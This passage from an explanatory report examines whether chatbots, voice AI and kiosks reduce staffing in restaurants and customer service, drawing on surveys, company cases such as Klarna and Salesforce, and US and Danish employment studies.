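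Refunds carry a different risk because a bot can pay them by mistake. A three-minute enquiry costs a small shop about 85 cents in wages, as calculated above, so one mistaken $12 refund cancels the wages saved on 14 enquiries. An owner can limit these losses by letting the bot pay only small refunds and sending the rest to staff.

### Can a restaurant manage with fewer employees?

McDonald's expects Archy to eventually save a typical restaurant at least 50 hours of labour a week. Its chief financial officer, Ian Borden, said the company does not intend to reduce staffing and that employees could spend the time on hospitality or on breading chicken by hand (Durbin, 2026, *McDonald’s bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover*).

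A saving of 50 hours a week is 214 minutes in each of two daily shifts. If an employee needs 45 seconds to take an order, a restaurant would have to automate about 570 orders a day to save that much. If AI completes 64% of a restaurant's 270 daily orders, the rate in Intouch's 2026 visits, it saves about 65 minutes per eight-hour shift, or close to zero if an employee has to listen to every order.

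Those minutes are spread across the shift, and the employee who takes orders often also takes payment and packs food. The table uses assumed times of 45 seconds for the order, 30 for payment and 60 for packing. It also limits each employee to at most 50 minutes of work an hour, since customers don't arrive evenly. Each cell shows the minutes of work per hour and the number of employees needed, excluding cooks.

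| Orders per hour | No automation | Voice AI completes 64% | Voice AI completes all | Kiosk or app that also takes payment |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 | 38 min, 1 | 30 min, 1 | 26 min, 1 | 17 min, 1 |
| 30 | 68 min, 2 | 53 min, 2 | 45 min, 1 | 30 min, 1 |
| 40 | 90 min, 2 | 71 min, 2 | 60 min, 2 | 40 min, 1 |
| 60 | 135 min, 3 | 106 min, 3 | 90 min, 2 | 60 min, 2 |

If voice AI completes 64% of orders, it doesn't save a position in any row of the table. It comes close at 30 and 60 orders an hour, where completing 78% would be enough. The software finishes 84% of the orders it starts, so a busy restaurant that kept it switched on might manage with one fewer employee at some hours. The quiet restaurant in the first row wouldn't save a position even if the software completed every order, because someone still has to hand over the food.

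Self-service kiosks and phone apps are older and can save more labour, because customers enter their orders and pay without an employee. In the table, they save a position in three of the four rows. Actual savings would be smaller if staff had to help customers use the kiosk. Restaurants may also gain less speed than published times suggest. In early 2025, customers who ordered by app spent 3 minutes and 34 seconds in the drive-through, compared with 5 minutes and 29 seconds for ordinary customers, but the app customers had ordered from the car park before the clock started. Intouch's shoppers timed these visits but did not count employees, so their results can't show whether kiosks or apps reduced staffing.

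McDonald's expects its new technology, supply-chain savings and marketing savings together to add roughly $100,000 a year in cash flow per American restaurant. At the median American cashier's wage, 50 hours of work a week cost about $41,000 a year. If employees spend those hours on hospitality instead of taking orders, the wage bill stays the same, and the extra cash flow has to come from higher sales or other savings. Franchisees also have to invest an extra $800,000 per restaurant over time, although McDonald's will cover part of it.

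Other chains may also find it hard to save money with technology. *QSRs move beyond tech testing to launch* (Gritton, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of 147 executives at large fast-food chains, in which only about half of operators gained meaningful benefits from even the most widely used technologies. Two equipment makers helped produce the survey, and they had little reason to understate the benefits.

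Taco Bell's owner, Yum Brands, says that staff stay longer because voice AI makes the job easier, and Omilia reports early signs of lower turnover. Neither claim comes from an independent study. If turnover does fall, restaurants would save on hiring and training. According to PYMNTS, 3.5% of American hotel and restaurant workers quit their jobs in August 2026, the highest rate of any industry. At that monthly rate, a restaurant with 20 employees would lose about eight a year. A chain that wanted fewer employees could therefore reduce its staff quickly by not replacing people who quit.

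## Have companies that use chatbots cut their service staff?

Most companies that use chatbots have not cut their service staff, if their managers' answers are right. In a Gartner survey of 275 service and support leaders, 21% said their organisation had reduced its human staff because of AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). Those organisations cut 16.7% of their workforce on average over the previous 18 months. Many more organisations are letting their service departments shrink without layoffs. The companies that announced the largest savings later gave different accounts of what happened to the jobs.

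### What the Gartner figures imply

Twenty-one per cent of 275 is about 58 organisations. If the other 217 made no cuts because of AI, the average reduction across the whole sample is:

0.21 × 16.7% = 3.5% over 18 months, or about 2.3% a year

This estimate gives a department of 20 people the same weight as one of 5,000. The reduction would be 6.7% if the organisations that made cuts employed 40% of the workers in the sample, and 1.7% if they employed 10%. Even if all departments were the same size, chance variation in the 21% alone would give a range of about 2.7% to 4.3%.

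The calculation also relies on leaders' views of what caused a reduction. A leader who stopped replacing workers who quit may not count this as an AI-related cut. In the same survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, so at least 24% had a freeze but no AI-related reduction. If each of these leaders' departments shrank by 5% because AI was taking over the work, the overall figure would rise from 3.5% to 4.7%.

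Attrition is more common than forced reductions. An earlier Gartner survey, which index.vn reproduces, found that 63% of service leaders were gradually reducing frontline staff through attrition. In the November survey, 20% of leaders reported forced reductions. Gartner (2026) announced in April that 31% had carried out AI-driven frontline layoffs or planned them by the end of March 2027, but that figure combines completed layoffs with planned ones.

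The share of organisations making cuts has hardly changed. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 leaders in October 2025 and found that 20% had reduced staff because of AI. The one-point difference from the earlier figure could easily be chance. Another 55% said their staffing was stable while they served more customers, though some of these organisations would probably have hired more staff without AI.

In the November survey, 7% of organisations had already rehired people after earlier reductions, and another 11% planned to do so within 18 months. Gartner (2026) had predicted in February that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027, and its analysts see the new figures as early support for that prediction. If all of the 7% are among the 21% that made AI-related cuts, a third of that group has already rehired. However, the survey would count an organisation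 that cut 100 people and took back five as having rehired.

### Why most executives report no effect

A broader survey found even less change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. Yet more than 90% of executives said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee.

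This is compatible with Gartner's 21%, because service workers make up a small part of most firms. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees cuts four of its 20 customer service workers. The head of service would report a 20% reduction, but total employment would fall by 0.4%, which the chief executive might reasonably describe as no effect. Many firms that use AI also don't use it for customer service. The most common use in the survey was generating text, and the executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

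The same executives expected more change over the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Average |
|---|---:|
| Productivity | +1.4% |
| Output | +0.8% |
| Employment, according to executives | –0.7% |
| Employment, according to American employees | +0.5% |

The executives' answers are consistent, since a firm that produces 0.8% more with workers who are 1.4% more productive needs about 0.6% fewer workers. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that a 0.7% fall in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. Executives in retail, wholesale, accommodation and food services, which involve a lot of contact with customers, expected larger job losses than average.

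Executives decide whom to hire, so their expectations are probably a better guide to their firms' plans than employees' expectations are. But plans can change quickly, and the survey ended in January 2026, so the answers don't reflect later improvements in AI agents.

### Where the jobs went at four companies

Company cases show how firms reduce service staff, which surveys mostly don't. The four cases below are well known because of what the companies announced, so they are not typical of firms that use chatbots.

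| Company | Layoffs of service staff | Transfers | Leavers not replaced | Outsourced posts | Claimed saving | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | None because of the chatbot, says its chief executive | Not stated | Yes, across the company | Fewer; number not stated | $60 million | Partial, from May 2025 |
| Salesforce | Not stated | "Hundreds" | Yes; number not stated | Not stated | 17% of support costs | None announced |
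| Commonwealth Bank | 45 planned | Offered after the reversal | Not stated | Not stated | 2,000 calls a week | Complete, August 2025 |
| Uber | 10% of the service organisation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None announced |

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, made the most famous claim. In February 2024 it announced that its chatbot was handling two thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time workers, Fortune (2024) reported. Conversations took two minutes instead of 11, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year.

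The claim is plausible as a measure of workload. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said that the chatbot handled 1.3 million enquiries a month, work that had previously taken about 800 people, according to OODAloop. That is about 1,600 enquiries per person, or ten an hour for someone working 160 hours a month. At 11 minutes per enquiry, each worker would need to handle about two chats at once, similar to the number handled by workers in the studies described above. But the comparison assumes that everyone who asked the chatbot would otherwise have asked a person, and it does not mean that 700 or 800 people lost their jobs.

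Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in February 2026 that nobody had lost their job. Klarna had used fewer workers from outside contractors, and those workers "just shifted" to other work, according to Customer Experience Dive. That claim is hard to check because Klarna did not employ them. Three months earlier, the same publication had reported that Klarna laid off workers in 2024.

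Klarna's own workforce also shrank, from about 4,500 employees when it stopped hiring in late 2023 to 3,500 in 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. About 20% of employees, or 900 people, leave each year, so attrition explains nearly all of the fall. These figures cover the whole company, including marketing and legal staff, but not service workers employed by contractors.

Siemiatkowski credits AI with a much larger reduction, from 7,000 employees to 3,000. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* dates the 7,000 figure to 2022 and attributes the fall to both attrition and layoffs. About 2,500 of the 4,000 lost jobs had gone by late 2023, before Klarna launched its chatbot. The company announced its big round of layoffs, about a tenth of its staff, in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

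In May 2025 Klarna seemed to change course. Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to reach a human, and Klarna began testing a group of remote workers who could log in when they wanted, as Uber drivers do. The company hoped these workers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" it still outsourced, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

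That number is surprisingly high. If the chatbot handled two thirds of enquiries and did the work of 800 people, the remaining third should have needed only 400 people at the same pace. Either those enquiries took far longer, or the contractors did a lot of work that the chatbot's figures leave out, such as telephone calls.

Siemiatkowski denies that the hiring was a retreat from AI. In November 2025 he said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time workers and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. But Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Active users rose by 32% over that year, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. Klarna may therefore have saved money even though its total spending rose. Still, the fall is modest for a company whose chatbot had been running for over a year, and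 it may have had other causes.

By February 2026 Siemiatkowski was saying that Klarna had focused too much on cost. The company now recruits part-time service workers from its own customers and reports very high satisfaction with them. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* that Klarna has deleted the 2024 press release about the 700 workers. Siemiatkowski still expects the total workforce to fall below 2,000 by 2030, mostly because the company will not replace people who leave.

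### Salesforce

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff* reported this as a cut, but heise online's *Salesforce CEO* reported that the company had transferred the 4,000 employees to other departments.

Salesforce's statement does not fully support either reading. The company said that it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved "hundreds" of employees to areas such as sales and professional services, according to VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025). If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, departures would have to account for more than 3,000 jobs. Benioff dated the figure of 9,000 to a year earlier, so a third of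 the support staff would have had to leave within about a year. Call centres do see turnover that high, but it would be unusual among software engineers. Some of the 4,000 may have been contractors or may have lost their jobs.

Salesforce's staff reduction also seems large for the chatbot's share of the work. AI and humans each handled about 1.5 million conversations, while support staff fell by 44%. At the large desk described above, a chatbot that handled 40% of contacts without a human reduced the number of workers needed by only 24%, because it took the quicker contacts. Salesforce's larger reduction would make sense if its AI agent took contacts of average length, or if the company also had other reasons to shrink the department.

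Support costs have fallen 17% since early 2025, much less than staffing, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Many of the workers may have left only near the end of that period, and the remaining engineers may have been paid more than those who left. Running the AI agent also costs money.

Salesforce maintained its account in 2026, writing that its AI agent resolves 63% of customers' questions and gets satisfaction scores close to those of its staff, and that the support team shrank "through attrition and redeployment".

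The company has also made several rounds of layoffs in 2026, but they mostly affected other departments. Silverman, in *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*, describes a cut of fewer than 1,000 jobs early in the year, including in marketing, product management and the AI agent business. Another round cut 133 jobs in Washington and California, mostly those of engineers, including some in technical support. The state filings did not mention AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*. Employees reported further layoffs in November, but Salesforce did not disclose how many.

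### Commonwealth Bank, Uber and the Australian banks

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to withdraw its planned job cuts within weeks of announcing them. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank admitted it had misjudged how many people it needed, apologised, and let the workers choose between staying, transferring and leaving.

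Even the bank's own figure did not justify the cuts. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours of work, so the 2,000 calls would have filled their time only if each took about 51 minutes. If a call took ten minutes, the bot would have saved the work of about nine people, or 11 if workers were busy 80% of the time.

The bank's later cuts were in technology. In July 2026 it said it would cut 176 roles and denied that the jobs were going overseas, according to iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*. The union called a later round "savage", according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). These cuts don't show whether the voice bot has since replaced any service workers.

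Uber is a more direct case. Moon (2026) reports in *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* that the company laid off 10% of its global customer service organisation in July 2026 in favour of using AI. Mullick (2026) adds in *Uber to cut 10% of customer service roles citing AI* that Uber was also restructuring its operations, which may account for some of the cuts. The reduction is smaller than the 16.7% average in Gartner's survey. It is also too early to tell whether the cuts will last, since Klarna took more than a year to start hiring people again.

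In November 2026 the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced two days of questions in parliament about thousands of job cuts. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) attributes the cuts to AI and offshoring together. If a bank introduces a voice bot and moves a call centre abroad in the same year, its total job losses don't show how many jobs the bot replaced.

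### Why company statements mislead in both directions

Companies have good reasons to exaggerate what AI saves. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public when it promoted its chatbot, and Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, wondered how much of the saving was a matter of appearances. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna told investors that revenue had risen by 104% since 2022 while operating expenses fell by 8%, and credited AI. It also reported revenue of $1.24 million per employee, but a company can raise revenue per employee by outsourcing work, because contractors' staff do not count as employees.

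Salesforce has a further motive for saying that AI agents replaced its support staff, because it sells those agents and the claim advertises them. Benioff calls the company "customer zero" for the agents, which now bring in more than $1.5 billion a year.

A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may also use AI as an excuse for job cuts because it would rather say that it is modernising. In other cases AI is the real reason for a cut, but the software can't yet do the work. Gartner (2026) found that 91% of customer service leaders were under pressure to implement AI that year. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, warns that organisations may cut staff based on what they expect AI to achieve and then have to rehire. Commonwealth Bank's cut of 45 jobs is an example.

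But companies also understate the effect of AI. They can freeze hiring without announcing it, and nobody can identify the people who would have filled the vacancies. A company that reduces a contract with a call centre may not know who lost their job. Companies also have reason to keep quiet because announcing cuts risks bad publicity. Siemiatkowski said that Klarna's 2024 announcement had made people angry, and Salesforce now describes its changes as "Reshaping, Not Reducing".

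Counts of layoffs attributed to AI have both problems. Human Resources Director (2026), in *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, reports that American employers blamed AI for nearly 21,000 job cuts in November 2026, the most since May, with increases in insurance and consumer goods. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), last updated in October 2026, counts more than 170,000 people affected that year. It includes layoffs for which companies or major media named AI or automation as a driver, though there may have been others.

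Neither number is specific to customer service, and both leave out jobs lost through attrition, which is how most service departments are shrinking. Salesforce's support department could add 4,000 layoffs to such a total or none, depending on how one interprets Benioff's statement.

### What happens to the remaining work

When a chatbot answers the simple questions, the remaining workers spend more of their day on complicated or upsetting ones. In the Gartner survey on index.vn, 85% of service leaders were also adding responsibilities to frontline jobs. Another Gartner survey, reported by MacTech (2026), found that nearly 80% of organisations planned to move at least some service workers into new roles and 84% planned to add new skills to frontline positions.

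Many of these moves have now happened. In the November survey, 71% of leaders were moving workers into different roles within service and support, and 39% were moving them to other parts of the business. More than half had hired specialists to support AI projects.

Some of the new work is keeping the chatbot accurate. Gartner's February survey found that 58% of leaders wanted to retrain service workers as knowledge management specialists, who correct and update the articles that both chatbots and customers rely on. If a shop changes its returns policy and nobody updates the article, the chatbot will keep giving customers the old rule.

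Others check the chatbot's answers. At Salesforce, Zachary Stauber runs a team that designs and evaluates the AI agent on the company's help site. When he needed to double the number of evaluators, the recruits came from the support department because they already knew the products and customers' problems with them. Salesforce has also created jobs for conversation designers, who plan how the AI agent talks with customers.

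Some support staff move to jobs other than working on the chatbot. Salesforce describes a support engineer, Ankita Piludaria, who joined a team that persuades customers to renew their contracts. Piludaria had to learn about pricing and revenue targets, and the team gave its recruits extra training before they took on a full workload. Technical knowledge still helped, because some customers wanted to leave over faults that an engineer could get fixed. Salesforce chose these success stories itself, and they do not cover the people who did not find a new position.

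The surveys do not show whether the new jobs make up for those lost, because they count organisations rather than workers. A company that cuts 100 service workers and hires two conversation designers would count once as having reduced its staff and once as having hired specialists.

The new jobs can also be less secure. The customers Klarna recruits work part-time to earn extra money, and the company wants such workers to replace its contractors' staff. If two people who each work ten hours a week replace one full-time worker, the number of people in customer service doubles while the paid hours fall by half.

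## Is customer service employment falling, and is AI the cause?

Customer service employment in the United States is falling quickly. Employers had 130,180 fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than a year earlier, a drop of 4.8%, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. AI is probably one of the causes, but the jobs were disappearing almost as fast a year earlier, when few firms had an AI agent. No study has measured AI's share of the fall. The best studies of AI and employment either combine many occupations or look at a different use of AI.

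### Three counts of the same job

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has three sets of figures for customer service representatives. One comes from a survey of employers and another from interviews with households. The third is the starting point for the Bureau's ten-year projections.

| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Employer survey, each May | 2,858,710 | 2,725,930 | 2,595,750 | –4.8% |
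| Projections series | – | 2,814,000 | 2,666,000 | –5.3% |
| Household survey, full-time employees | 2,157,000 | 1,936,000 | 1,928,000 | –0.4% |

Employers reported 2,067,700 customer service jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*. The count was 38% higher 18 years later, in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, but fell by 4.6% the next year and 4.8% the year after.

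The household figures, from FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), show a similar fall over the two years, 10.6% compared with 9.2% in the employer survey, but almost all of it came in 2024. The employer survey combines three years of responses, so it would spread a sudden drop over several annual counts. The household survey includes relatively few service workers, so its yearly changes are noisy. If its timing is right, the decline had nearly stopped by 2025, just as AI agents were spreading, which would be odd if AI were the main cause.

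Customer service has also done worse than most other jobs that AI might affect. In November 2024 the Bureau listed 18 such occupations, with about 10 million workers. Their combined employment fell by 0.2%, or about 20,000, in the year to May 2025, so the 17 occupations other than customer service together gained about 110,000 jobs. That growth came from medical secretaries, because health care is expanding. Without them, the group shrank by 1.6%, the Daily Herald reports.

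### Has the fall forecast for 2034 already happened?

A widely repeated claim is that customer service employment had already fallen below the level forecast for 2034 by 2025. *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, a post by Lewis on a voice AI seller's blog, attributes its figures to the research firm CMP Research. By those figures, employment was 2,595,750 in 2025, compared with a forecast of 2,673,300 for 2034, and more than 218,000 jobs were lost in a single year.

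These figures mix two series. The 2025 number comes from the employer survey, which leaves out the self-employed. The forecast comes from the projections series, which includes them, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026). In 2024 the projections series was 88,000 higher than the survey. Subtracting the 2025 survey count from the 2024 projections figure gives the loss of 218,000. In the survey alone, the loss was 130,180.

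The forecast in the claim is also slightly off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast 2,660,300, a fall of 5.5%. The claim's figure is exactly 95% of 2,814,000, so someone probably applied a rounded 5% fall.

A proper comparison uses the projections series for both years. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put employment in 2025 at 2,666,000, so the share of the forecast fall that had already happened was:

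(2,814,000 – 2,666,000) ÷ (2,814,000 – 2,660,300) = 148,000 ÷ 153,700 = 96%

The claim is therefore nearly right in substance, though its details are wrong. Employment fell in one year by almost as much as the Bureau had expected over ten, but was still 5,700 above the 2034 forecast. If the forecast 5.5% fall is applied to the employer survey instead, 87% of it had happened by May 2025. The Bureau may have changed its data or methods between the two editions, so neither percentage is exact.

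The new forecast is for 2,524,100 jobs in 2035, a further fall of 5.3%, or about 14,000 jobs a year. That is a tenth of the recent pace. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau warns readers to pay more attention to a forecast's direction than to its exact value, and says it adjusts conservatively for new technology. The forecast is therefore weak evidence that the decline will slow.

According to TechInformed, the Bureau expects better speech and language software to let computers handle more customer contacts. It also gives customer service its highest rating for AI exposure, the degree to which AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks. Exposure alone does not predict job losses. Web developers have the same rating, but the Bureau expects their number to grow by nearly 4%.

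Firms could have made the whole recent reduction without layoffs, by not replacing some of the people who left. The Bureau's 2024–34 forecast included 341,700 openings a year for customer service representatives, all to replace people who leave, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2025). The employer survey shows a loss of 130,180 jobs, which equals 38% of one year's openings.

### Vacancies and pay

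Employment can fall because firms want fewer workers or because they can't find enough. Vacancies help distinguish the two, since firms that can't find staff keep advertising. American customer service vacancies are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while vacancies overall are still above theirs, according to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*, which uses data from the job site Indeed. Firms therefore seem to want fewer service workers. Economists at Goldman Sachs found that openings have also fallen below their pre-pandemic level across the jobs that AI is most likely to replace.

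Pay has held up better than employment. Median pay for customer service representatives rose by 29.0% between May 2019 and May 2025, compared with 24.5% for the typical occupation, according to WageDex, a site that publishes the Bureau's wage data. Between May 2024 and May 2025, it rose by 4.5%, from the $42,830 given in *Customer Service Representatives salary* to $44,770, while the median for all jobs rose by 3.0%. Forrester finds that pay growth has stalled since then.

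Median pay can rise when a firm shrinks by no longer hiring beginners, so a rise does not prove that demand for workers is strong. Suppose five service workers earn $36,000, $40,000, $44,000, $48,000 and $52,000. If the newest and lowest-paid worker leaves and is not replaced, the median rises from $44,000 to $46,000, or 4.5%, although nobody has had a raise.

### What else changed after 2022?

To find out how many jobs AI has removed, researchers would need to know how many service workers firms would employ without it. Economists call this an identification problem because several causes could have produced the same employment data. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while several other changes were also affecting customer service.

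**Hiring after the pandemic** is a strong alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in customer service employment. In the household survey, full-time customer service employment rose by 294,000 between 2021 and 2023, then fell by 229,000 by 2025, when it was still 3.5% above its 2021 level. Firms may have hired too many people while online orders and enquiries were unusually high.

**Interest rates** began to rise in March 2022. Higher rates can lead fewer people to take out mortgages or move house, so banks and insurers get fewer enquiries. Finance and insurance employ about 18% of customer service representatives. No study has measured this effect for customer service alone. A Census Bureau study by Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI to monetary policy, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results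 on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026).

**Offshoring** removes a job from the American count even if a person still does the work. Fortune China (2026) reports that call centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Where will call center workers go* argues that outsourcing was already shrinking American customer service before 2022. AI and offshoring are also hard to separate, because AI assistants that improve workers' written English make it easier to move the work abroad.

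**Web self-service**, a form of automation that doesn't depend on language models, had been replacing simple customer contacts for years. Before ChatGPT, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected customer service employment to fall by 2% between 2019 and 2029 as more tasks moved to the internet. That is about 0.2% a year, so self-service can't explain most of a fall of nearly 5% a year unless it suddenly sped up.

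Service managers' reports give a very rough idea of AI's share of the decline. The Gartner survey described above implies that AI reduced service staff by about 2.3% a year, half the rate at which the American employer count fell, but the survey covers a later period.

### Young workers in American payroll data

The most discussed evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the most exposed fifth.

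Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The gap between them is:

1 – 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19, or 19%

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in less exposed work such as cleaning and nursing assistance, so employment itself fell by less than 19%. Older workers had no comparable gap. Across all age groups, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by 4%, compared with 6% for all workers in the sample.

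Customer service is therefore doing much worse than exposed jobs in general, and fewer jobs for young workers can't explain all of the decline. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample. If their share of customer service is similar, a 19% gap would lower total customer service employment by less than 2%, while the employer count fell by 9% in two years. Either older service workers are affected too, or much of the fall happened at firms outside the sample. The sample has too few shops and restaurants, although retail employs 17% of customer service representatives, and it includes hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees.

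The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. The share of workers leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. This fits the attrition that service managers report.

### Does the payroll evidence point to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. But they found that employment of young workers fell in jobs where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI (automating use) and not in jobs where people mostly work with it, which is hard to explain without AI. They classified the jobs using Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models. One standard deviation more automating use was associated with 8–10% lower employment at ages 22–25, and the association weakened with age. In the newer usage data, customer service is among the occupations with the most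 automating use.

The results varied depending on which other explanation the researchers adjusted for. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22–25. The gap differs slightly from the 19% above because it covers only those two fifths and a smaller set of firms, with records back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap |
|---|---:|
| None | –17.9% |
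| Sensitivity to interest rates | –17.8% |
| Working from home | –15.2% |
| Share of workers with a degree | –9.1%, weakly significant |
| All three | –8.0%, not statistically significant |

Interest rates seem to explain almost nothing, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may miss how the 2022 rise in rates affected office work.

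Adjusting for education halves the gap. This may be because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. Or something else may have hurt young graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. Which explanation is right matters less for customer service, because the job typically requires only a high school diploma. Among occupations with few graduates, young workers' employment still fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed, and the difference extended to workers aged up to 30.

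The pandemic matters more. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to other jobs up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, and this reversal was complete by late 2022. The remaining fall of about 17 points needs another explanation, and the gap kept growing until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

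Outsourcing is harder to rule out as a cause. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, which are difficult to move abroad. But customer service by phone or chat is among the easiest work to move, so this result is only weak evidence against outsourcing there.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2% in the ADP data but only 2.2% in the American Community Survey, a national survey, and the 2.2% estimate is not statistically different from zero. The two estimates are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23% and 21%. They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The 19% figure therefore may not apply to the whole country, although the gap at banks and insurers, which employ many service workers, looks real.

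The headline figure was a 13% decline in the first version, in August 2025, and 16% in a later one. Both figures adjust for events that affected whole firms, while the 19% is a simpler comparison. That comparison would have given 15% in the first version, so the gap has widened by four percentage points, not six.

### Other American evidence

The monthly household survey also shows young workers in exposed jobs falling behind, but mainly because employment grew among other workers. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares average employment from July 2025 to September 2026 with an earlier base period. Across three sets of estimates, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 0.2–3.5% higher, which is too close to zero to call a change. Employment rose by roughly 7–8% among young people in other jobs and by 5–9% among workers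 aged 30–49 in exposed jobs.

Taking the four groups together, employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell by about 7–12% in relative terms. A newspaper could report the same data as a 12% relative decline or as no decline.

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) studied the risk of unemployment instead. It rose in exposed occupations, including office support, before ChatGPT came out, and did not get worse from 2023 to 2025. This is evidence against mass layoffs caused by AI. It is weaker evidence against an effect on hiring, because a young person who never gets a first job in customer service may not be recorded as an unemployed service worker. Anthropic's study, described in CMSWire's *Anthropic Finds Customer Service Reps Among Jobs Most Vulnerable to AI*, likewise found little effect on unemployment but early signs of slower hiring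 of young people.

The newest evidence, from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), concerns AI agents. The researchers combined 34.8 million job postings by listed American firms with usage records for more than 400 AI models. They estimated each firm's exposure from how its share price moved with weekly use of AI agents. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. The difference was in jobs below senior level. General AI use was not linked to lower growth in postings once the researchers accounted for agents.

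If this is correct, studies that end in 2024 may have missed the technology that matters most. But share prices can move with AI use for many reasons, and investors may sell shares in firms that are about to cut hiring anyway. The results also cover all occupations, not just customer service.

### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Most of the American studies compare occupations without data on which firms use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected such data by surveying about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 exposed occupations that include customer support. They linked the answers to official records of monthly pay and hours up to December 2024, and used difference-in-differences to compare workers and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots with those that had not.

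Workers who used chatbots had no detectable change in earnings, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had no detectable change in total hours. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%, according to FlowingData (2025), so the revised estimates are slightly less precise but support the same conclusion.

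Young workers' share of employment did fall in several of the Danish occupations, customer support among them, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a drop of more than a third of a percentage point at those workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, so the most that adoption could explain is:

0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

The overall drop was about 0.6 points, so adoption explains less than a quarter of it and perhaps none. The rest may come from the wider economy, or from firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

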